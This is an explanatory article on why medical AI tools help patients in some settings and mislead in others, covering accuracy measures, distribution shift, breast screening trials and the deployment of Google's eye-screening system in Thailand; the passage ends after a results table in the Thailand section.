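# Why the same medical AI helps patients in one setting and misleads in another

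## From an AI output to a patient's outcome

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in information about a patient and returns something a clinician would otherwise supply, such as a mark on a suspicious patch of an X-ray, an estimate of the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), or an answer to a question about a rash. Most tools that read scans or predict illness are classifiers. Their makers train them on thousands of past cases with known answers, and they give each new case a number that is higher the more it resembles past cases of the disease. Chatbots use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, to answer questions in ordinary language.

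Hospitals, screening programmes and the public now use both kinds, with mixed results. The same or nearly the same product can find more disease in one place and mostly raise false alarms in another. The software accounts for only part of this difference. Places also differ in their patients, their scanners, the score at which the tool flags a case, who reads the flag and what care is available afterwards.

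### The path of one flag

Six steps connect a patient's scan to the patient's outcome. Someone has to capture a usable image. The model turns the image into a score, and the tool flags the scan if the score is above a set threshold. The result then reaches someone, who may or may not act on it, and the patient may or may not be treated.

Problems can arise before the model produces a score. The systematic review *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes a tool that looks for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. In two Australian general practices, staff obtained analysable images from only 277 of 414 people. The tool's reported sensitivity and specificity apply only to those 277, and the remaining third of participants got no result.

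The later steps are easiest to follow in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays requested by primary care at five English hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested version 4.0 of qXR, which marks 29 kinds of abnormality and is made by the Indian company Qure.ai. Staff reporting the X-rays could see the marks in both groups. On randomly chosen days, the software also sent a notice to the radiology worklist so that staff could report suspicious X-rays first.

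The notice cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan, the more detailed test that follows, was 53 days in both groups. Diagnosis of lung cancer took 44 days with the notice and 46 without, a difference well within what chance could produce, and neither the time to treatment nor the stage of the cancers differed significantly. In a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that ran the study, its leader, Nick Woznitza, said the bottleneck was everything that happens after reporting. England's national pathway calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 of the 13,347 CT scans in the trial were done that quickly.

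Unlike LungIMPACT, an earlier study by some of the same researchers changed the steps after the X-ray report. A radiographer reported each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, but the study had only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

LungIMPACT also provides limited evidence about what happens when a person overrules the software. In 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer, qXR had marked the X-ray as abnormal and the human report called it normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays both had called abnormal. The 53 reports may not all have been human errors, because qXR's marks counted even if the abnormality was unrelated to the cancer, and Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite mistakes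 by the reporter.

Researchers measure accuracy at the second step, when the model produces its score, or just after it, once they have applied a threshold. Benefit appears only at the last step. Battiato, Montoya Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *The accuracy–utility gap* that accuracy is a property of a model under particular conditions, while usefulness is a property of the whole pathway, and that proving one does not prove the other. The evidence from primary care supports this so far. Jain and colleagues found ten real-world studies there of AI tools for clinicians, published up to the end of 2025. One tool, which reads heart tracings, raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% of patients to 2.1%. Only two trials measured outcomes that matter to patients directly, and neither showed a benefit. Two trials are too few to judge whether these tools help patients, but the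 small number shows how rarely researchers have measured this.

A model can be accurate in use and still harm patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call such cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, and doctors therefore withhold a treatment that would have helped them. The patients then do badly, as predicted, and the model looks highly accurate.

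### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is what a patient with a positive result wants to know.

The fourth measure, the AUC (area under the curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss serious faults. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) show this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model with an AUC of 0.91 that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If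 all its estimates were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but the model would advise against major surgery for a woman who almost certainly has cancer.

The threshold is a medical choice as much as a technical one. Surgeons often use a 10% threshold with ADNEX, which means they accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. A woman with an estimated risk of 20% would therefore get the larger operation under a 10% threshold and the smaller one under a 40% threshold.

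Even with the same model and threshold, the chance that a flagged patient has the disease depends on how common the disease is. Consider, for example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity used on 1,000 people.

| | Disease in 20% of people | Disease in 1% of people |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 9 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 1 |
| False alarms | 80 | 99 |
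| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260 (69%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |

The test is the same in both columns. When the disease is rare, the healthy group is so large that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than true ones. A specialist clinic, where doctors have already picked out the likely cases, resembles the left column, and a programme that screens the general public resembles the right one. A flag that is right 8% of the time is still useful, because the flagged person's risk is eight times the average and only one of the 892 people cleared has the disease. But it is a reason for a second test rather than immediate treatment, since a service that treated everyone flagged would treat eleven healthy people for every sick one.

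### When the hospital changes

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when a tool moves to a new setting, but they often change. Distribution shift, a difference in patients, equipment or practices between a model's training data and the setting where it is used, can cause this. The standard check for it is external validation, which tests the model on patients from places that supplied none of its training data.

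In an early study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The networks are long out of date, but the study's design is still instructive.

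The models did worse on X-rays from other hospitals in three of five comparisons. The model trained on Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.802 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on those from the NIH. The NIH model's AUC was 0.750 on NIH X-rays and 0.695 on those from Mount Sinai. A model trained on X-rays from both places had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled X-rays and 0.815 on those from Indiana. The other two comparisons tested the single-hospital models on the Indiana X-rays and found no significant drop, but that set included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so they could easily have missed a real drop.

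Part of the explanation is that an X-ray contains clues to which hospital it came from. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital instead of the disease, it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. Even without the token, most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital.

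Such a clue is useful to a model because pneumonia was far more common at one hospital. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, partly because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and partly because the labelling there was looser. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled set. Training rewards any pattern that improves the score, so a network can learn to use the hospital as a stand-in for the disease. The joint model scored 0.931 on the pooled set, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, where the hospital clue cannot help.

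To test this, the team built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5% of the X-rays from each hospital showed pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the model could use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, and its score rose to 0.899 at those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Training a model for a single hospital does not remove the problem, because Mount Sinai's emergency department and wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two apart every time.

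Lower prevalence at the NIH also meant that fewer of the Mount Sinai model's flags were correct. With the threshold set to catch 95% of cases at each site, 48% of its flags were correct at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at the NIH. Specificity also fell, from 43% to 18%, but even if it had stayed at 43%, only about 2% of the flags at the NIH would have been correct.

Can a hospital see such a failure coming? Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, devised an estimate that needs no data from the new site. They shuffle the pixels of every image at random, so that no lung or rib survives, and train the same type of model on the result. With no anatomy left, the AUC ought to be 0.5. Anything above that, they reason, comes from overall brightness and contrast, which reflect how a hospital takes its pictures. They subtract the excess:

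estimated AUC elsewhere = AUC at home − (AUC on shuffled images − 0.5)

One chest X-ray model had a home score of 0.85 and a shuffled score of 0.63. Its estimated score elsewhere, calculated from unrounded scores, was 0.73, which matched its actual score on X-rays from another institution. Across 13 datasets, which included heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge notes, the average AUC was 0.87 at home and 0.68 elsewhere, and the average estimate was 0.64. Individual estimates can be far off. For a model that reads heart tracings, the estimate was 0.52 and the actual score was 0.70. The method's assumption is also debatable, because brightness is sometimes a real sign of disease (fluid makes a lung look whiter), and the subtraction removes that signal too.

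A hospital that has its own X-rays but nobody to label them can also use them to compare models. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) ranked six ready-made models for a new site by how cleanly each one separated the site's unlabelled images into two groups. After each model was fitted to labelled X-rays from elsewhere, the ranking matched the models' true order of performance, except that two neighbouring models were swapped. The test covered one disease, pneumonia, and one target collection. When thousands of labelled X-rays from the original hospital were available, choosing the model that did best on those worked at least as well.

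### Who stands between the output and the patient

Clinics put the same kind of output to work in different ways, and the arrangement determines which errors anybody has a chance to catch.

- AI as second reader: a clinician reads the image, the software analyses it as well, and the clinician decides. The clinician can dismiss a false alarm and can still find what the software missed.
- AI as filter: the output determines which cases a person reads, or how many people read them, as in some breast screening trials. If nobody reads the cases that the software clears, nobody catches its misses.
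- AI as alert: the software runs in the background and notifies staff when a score crosses the threshold, as in LungIMPACT and in most sepsis tools. Frequent false alarms can teach staff to ignore it, and silence can reassure them wrongly.
- AI followed by a confirmatory test: a flag leads to a further examination or laboratory test that settles whether it was right. Tuberculosis programmes work this way when they follow a suspicious X-ray with a sputum test. The second test weeds out false alarms but does nothing for the people the software cleared, who never take it. The first stage may be autonomous use, in which the output leads to a decision without a clinician checking it.
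- AI used by the patient alone: someone consults a phone app or a chatbot and decides whether to see a doctor. A wrong answer meets no check unless the person happens to seek one.

Second readers, filters and alerts all rely on human review, in which a person can change or reject the output before it affects the patient. The main concern about this review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), and later experiments have found it in clinicians too.

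## Breast screening: two generations of computer assistance

In the late 1990s American clinics began to buy software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and two large studies found that it brought women little or no benefit. Since 2021 European screening programmes have tested newer software that also scores the whole exam, and their radiologists have found more cancers with it. The software improved between the two periods, but the number of people reading each mammogram and what they saw on the screen also differed.

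The task has changed little. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms, and radiologists find cancer in roughly four to seven of every 1,000. When something looks suspicious, they recall the woman for more imaging and sometimes for a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for laboratory testing. Most recalled women do not have cancer. Screening can also miss a cancer, which comes to light later as an interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines this as a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one.

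### Marks for a single reader

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection, or CAD, for mammography in 1998. The program marked areas on the image, and the radiologist decided whether any needed follow-up. In 2001 radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, raised its payment for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, reported that CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

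In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a large study of CAD in everyday practice. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities installed CAD between 1998 and 2002, all using ImageChecker from R2 Technology. The team could compare results at those seven before and after installation, and also compare them with the 36 facilities that never installed CAD.

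After the seven facilities installed CAD, their radiologists recalled 13.2% of women, up from 10.1%. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by a fifth. The radiologists found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, barely more than the 4.15 they had found before. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to distinguish that rise from chance. The team estimated that CAD led radiologists to recall about 157 women for each additional cancer found. Radiologists at these facilities had fewer years of experience than those elsewhere, but the fall in specificity remained after the team adjusted for experience and caseload.

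CAD was new then, and many of the images were on film. Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison on digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists read 495,818 exams with CAD and 129,807 without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 exams either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the result, so inexperience with the program does not explain it.

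CAD may have led some radiologists to miss more cancers. Among the 107 who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. This was a subgroup analysis, and the radiologists may have used CAD more on difficult cases, so Lehman and colleagues advise caution.

The number of false marks explains much of this. Lehman and colleagues take the most optimistic estimate, that CAD raises sensitivity by a fifth. CAD would then reveal one more cancer among 1,000 women, but it would also put between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. The radiologist has to act on the one good mark and dismiss all the others. Radiologists who take the marks seriously will recall more healthy women, as happened in Fenton's study, while those who learn to ignore them will work much as before. The latter fits the later study, where recall was 8.7% with CAD and 9.1% without.

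A radiologist can also take the absence of a mark as reassurance. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lump abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. Most American practices had no second radiologist to correct such an error.

Some studies were more encouraging. In 2008 a team led by the radiologist Matthew Gromet found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. In a 2003 test, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms with and without CAD, including 31 sets from women who later had interval cancers. With CAD, they caught 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%, but also recalled 23.9% of the cancer-free cases, up from 16.9%.

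Each extra cancer found would come with far more false alarms in a screening clinic than in this test, because about one in 200 cases in a clinic is a cancer, compared with a quarter of the test cases. CAD put at least one mark on 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases, so a mark was very weak evidence of cancer.

### One reader or two, depending on the score

The strongest evidence for the newer software comes from MASAI, a randomised trial at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe.

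In the other group, a program called Transpara (version 1.7, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical) first analysed each mammogram and gave it a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read exams scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study of the same software. Transpara also marked suspicious findings on the image for the radiologists, according to Lund University (2026). The radiologists still decided which women to recall.

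The table gives the full results, from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and from Sánchez's review.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
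| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings. If every control exam was read exactly twice, only about 12% of the exams in the AI group had a second reader.

The rise in cancers found at screening, which Sánchez gives as 29% with a plausible range from 9% to 51%, is well beyond chance. Reports of the trial, including the one from ecancer, describe a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests only whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The AI group passed that test, so MASAI shows that radiologists can do far fewer readings without a notable rise in missed cancers, though it does not establish that fewer cancers are missed.

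Most of the nearly seven-point rise in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. The trial counted interval cancers as missed, and the AI group had only 11 fewer of those than the control group, but 76 more cancers found at screening. If the AI group had found only 262 cancers at screening, as the control group did, and still had 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 76%.

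Two large groups drawn at random should develop about the same number of cancers over two years, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may account for some of the difference. The remaining extra cancers either would have been found after the two years, so the women were diagnosed earlier, or would never have caused problems. Doctors call the second possibility overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment.

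An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the benefit is probably real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next round of screening will be a better test, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the software led to earlier diagnoses. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnie that the team plans to study that round.

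The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though these counts are small. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hard to read, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine and radiologists who had moderate to long experience, so a clinic with less experienced radiologists or other equipment cannot assume the same results.

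### When radiologists choose which scans the AI helps with

The German study PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), was more varied. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists worked with machines from five manufacturers, and two radiologists read each exam, with or without AI. The software was Vara MG, made by the Berlin company Vara, which employs some of the study's authors. Vara updated the program ten times during the study.

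Vara's program works differently from CAD. It tags the exams it rates as clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For a small group it rates as highly suspicious, it shows nothing while the radiologist reads the images. If the radiologist then clears the exam, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net.

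The safety net applied to 3,959 of the 260,739 exams in the AI group, but radiologists saw only 2,233 alerts because they had already judged many of the other exams suspicious. They changed their minds in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer, or about one for every 11 alerts seen. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That is probably too strong, because the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

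After adjustment, the study's overall detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. Adjusted recall rates were nearly equal, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The raw detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the raw recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4, so the adjustment reversed the direction of the difference in recall.

The adjustment was necessary because the study was not randomised. Radiologists decided exam by exam whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tags before deciding. Some read all the normal-tagged exams in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the comparison group had a higher proportion of suspicious exams than the AI group.

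The researchers discovered this during the study and changed their analysis plan. The new analysis gave most weight to exams that could easily have ended up in either group, judging by who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. Several alternative methods gave similar results. The researchers also ran the analysis on a sham intervention that could have no effect, and it estimated an effect of 0.8%, with a range from about −10% to +12%. This is somewhat reassuring, but radiologists may also have picked their viewer for reasons that no record captured, such as how awkward an image looked. PRAIM is good evidence that the approach works across many sites and machines, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect.

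Ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, accounted for about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women. In some women these cells never spread. The increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. In Lehman's study, CAD also found more of these early lesions (1.2 per 1,000 exams with CAD, 0.9 without) but no more invasive cancers. German radiologists may be catching disease sooner, or treating more women who do not need it. Interval cancers could help to tell which, but they had not yet been counted when the study appeared.

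### Leaving two-thirds of the scans unread

In both MASAI and PRAIM, at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram. Jessie Gommers, MASAI's first author, said, "Our study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". That is right about MASAI, because its software never cleared anyone by itself. For the same reason, MASAI cannot show that a human has to read every scan.

A Spanish trial called AITIC did try this. A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and had every exam assessed in two ways. Two radiologists read each exam as usual, and in a separate assessment, Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, scored it first. In that second assessment, exams scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read those scoring 8 to 10 with the software's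 help. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives these thresholds.

In the trial reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the AI strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and the usual reading found 6.3. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, but it led to 14.8% more recalls and did not meet the non-inferiority criterion for recall. Allegretto (2026), in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 5.5% with AI and 4.8% without, but mistakenly describes them as non-inferior. The AI strategy found about 30 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women, or about seven extra recalls per extra cancer. That is far fewer than the 157 that Fenton's team estimated for CAD, though the extra recalls are still a burden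 on the women concerned.

The strategy treated the unread exams as normal and recalled nobody because of them, so the extra recalls must have come from the remaining third, which two radiologists read with AI support. The PRAIM results are consistent with this. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated them as if nobody had read the normal-tagged exams, recalls were 15% lower than without AI, and detection was still 16.7% higher.

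The detection rate in AITIC is a net figure, so extra cancers found in the exams that radiologists read can mask cancers missed in the unread exams. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* applied the same cut-off, scores of 1 to 7, to 99,489 past Norwegian exams. Leaving the exams with those scores unread would have removed 70.8% of the reading and missed 21 of the 688 cancers that radiologists had found, or 3.1%. At that rate, Córdoba's unread exams would have held about six of the nearly 200 cancers that the usual reading found. In PRAIM, which used different software and a different cut-off, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 exams that the AI had tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800.

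AITIC was precise because it tested both strategies on the same women, so differences between patients could not distort the result. This design also protected the women, because two radiologists read every exam and could find a cancer that the software had dismissed. For the same reason, the trial cannot show what happens to women when nobody reads their scans. A woman could be treated for a cancer that either strategy found, so no group's later interval cancers or deaths reflect the AI strategy alone. A clinic that adopted the strategy would lose the double reading that exposed the software's misses. If a new scanner or an update made the scores less reliable, the clinic might not find out until interval cancers appeared.

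AITIC therefore weakens the claim that screening will find as many cancers as before only if a radiologist reads every mammogram. A trial would need to randomise women and follow them for years to show whether radiologists can safely stop reading every one. ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* acknowledges that the FDA has not cleared Transpara for this use.

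### What the software explains, and what the workflow explains

The newer software is better than CAD, and most of the improvement seems to be that it flags far fewer cancer-free exams. In the 2003 test, CAD marked 82% of the cancer-free cases. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a study of 13,896 exams, a modern system gave its top score to about 9% of them. The difference is much less clear for interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. CAD marked 16 of 31, and the modern system gave its top score to 122 of 305. The comparison is rough because the 2003 test used cancers that had left some trace on the earlier image.

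That advance made the new workflows possible. The modern system can sort exams into those that need one reader and those that need two, which a program that marks four healthy exams in five cannot do. It also reads about as well as one radiologist. With its threshold set to match the first radiologist's specificity, it caught 68.3% of the cancers in the Norwegian sample, compared with 68.6% for the radiologist.

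Further upgrades may add less. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared Transpara 1.7 with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, where radiologists most need help, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, showing no improvement. The paper suggests that accuracy may be nearing a ceiling and that the remaining task is to combine software and radiologists well.

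How a clinic combines the program with its radiologists clearly matters. MASAI, in Sweden, and AITIC, in Córdoba, used the same version of the same program, but specificity did not change in MASAI, while recalls rose by 15% in AITIC. The Swedish radiologists started with a recall rate of about 2%, less than half of Córdoba's, and the two trials divided the exams differently. Within AITIC, the result also depended on the type of imaging. With ordinary mammograms, cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds up a picture of the breast in slices, neither changed much.

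Other studies have also found benefits. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of another company's software, AI replaced one of two radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues report that the radiologist and AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. This gain in detection is far smaller than MASAI's, perhaps partly because the software was different.

Double reading was also the standard of comparison in MASAI. Most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and the software more than made up for the missing reader. American clinics usually have only one reader, so they could not cut their readings by 44% by dropping the second. The software would instead help a lone radiologist, as CAD did. Better scores and fewer false marks ought to make that help more useful than CAD's, but MASAI did not test this.

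The double-reading programmes also have more chances to catch a false alarm. In Germany, when either radiologist finds an exam suspicious, both discuss it with a senior colleague before anyone recalls the woman. In PRAIM's AI group, 12.4% of exams went to such a meeting and 4.4% of women were recalled. If a false mark misleads one radiologist, the meeting can still reject it, whereas in a practice with a single reader it can lead straight to a recall.

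The effect of readers' experience is harder to assess. CAD still did badly after Fenton's team adjusted for experience, so inexperienced readers were not the main cause. Even so, experienced readers may have contributed to MASAI's success, because a radiologist who reads alone has to recognise when the software is wrong, and wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate in an experiment.

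No trial has tested CAD in the Swedish workflow or compared old and new software under both single and double reading, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from the software and how much from the workflow. To answer part of that question, Lång's team is running Transpara on the control group's mammograms, which radiologists read without AI, she told AuntMinnie in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The comparison should show whether radiologists with AI miss fewer cancers in high-scoring exams and raise fewer false alarms in low-scoring ones. For now, the most likely explanation is that the gains required software with a low rate of false flags, and that second readers and consensus meetings kept a more sensitive system from recalling many more healthy women.

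### The English trial

In November 2026 England launched a trial more than six times the size of MASAI. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), the £10 million trial will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and assess whether AI tools can improve early detection of cancer. Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) describes the question as whether an AI tool helps radiologists detect the disease, so the trial is more about supporting radiologists than replacing them.

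*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested AI in place of the second radiologist on past mammograms from 50,000 women at two National Health Service centres in England. Human readers settled the cases that needed arbitration, as they would in practice, with 8,732 cases divided among 22 readers. Sensitivity and specificity after arbitration were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5%. Because the women had been screened long before the study, nothing the AI flagged could change their care.

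The new trial's size could help most with the question MASAI left open. If half the women are in each group and interval cancers are as common as in Sweden, a 12% reduction would mean about 540 interval cancers with AI and 615 without, a difference that chance would seldom produce. The answer will take time because England invites women for screening only every three years, and a cancer missed at the last appointment in the trial may not be found until shortly before the next one.

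## Eye and tuberculosis screening where no specialist is present

The breast programmes all had radiologists, and the trials tested how many of them should read each scan. Many clinics that screen for diabetic eye disease or tuberculosis have nobody on site qualified to read the image. Patients there may wait weeks for a reading from elsewhere, or never get one. Software can give an answer in minutes, but often no clinician checks it before the patient goes home.

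Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, which early treatment usually prevents. A nurse or technician photographs the retina, and a trained grader looks for leaking or blocked vessels. Many programmes refer patients to an eye doctor once the damage is at least moderate, a level they call referable retinopathy. The most dangerous stage is proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new vessels grow.

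### Google's system, from the laboratory to Thailand

In 2016 a Google team led by Varun Gulshan published *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for detection of diabetic retinopathy*. The team trained a neural network on about 128,000 photographs that ophthalmologists had graded, then tested it on two other collections. The network's AUC was 0.991 on the larger collection, which had nearly 10,000 photographs. One threshold gave a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1%, and a more cautious one gave 97.5% and 93.4%. These figures covered only photographs good enough to grade.

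Thailand was an obvious place to use such a system because it had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues first tried the software on 25,326 stored photographs from the national programme in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). The software caught 97% of referable cases, compared with 74% for the programme's own graders, and its specificity was about two percentage points lower than theirs. Again, the researchers used only photographs clear enough to grade.

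Google then installed the system in working clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of them over eight months for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Before the software arrived, nurses photographed the retina and emailed the images to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks. The specialist typically took another week or two to reply. Most nurses felt able to spot retinopathy but not to grade it, and one said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

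The software could return a result in less than ten minutes, but only if it accepted the photograph. Its designers had set it to reject poor images because a blurred or dark patch might hide disease. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in badly lit rooms, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. At first, the study's rules required every patient with a rejected image to see an ophthalmologist, which could mean taking a day off work and traveling to another clinic. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no disease in a rejected image, and some lost time retaking or editing it.

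The clinics also had to send the images to a remote server for analysis, and several had slow connections. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

Rejecting bad images was a reasonable safety rule, but its effect on patients depended on the clinic. In a hospital with an eye department, a rejection means a short walk for the patient, but in rural Thailand it led to the specialist visit that the software was supposed to make unnecessary. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team changed the rule so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records and referred only those who seemed to need it. Fewer patients then had to make a needless trip, although the software stayed the same.

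The system helped some nurses refer patients confidently on the spot, and several hoped to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed the nurses' own readings. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with the tool.

A parallel accuracy study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave each patient a result during the visit, and a regional retina specialist later read every image for safety. A separate panel of retina specialists supplied the reference diagnosis.

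| Retinopathy that threatens sight | Google's system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

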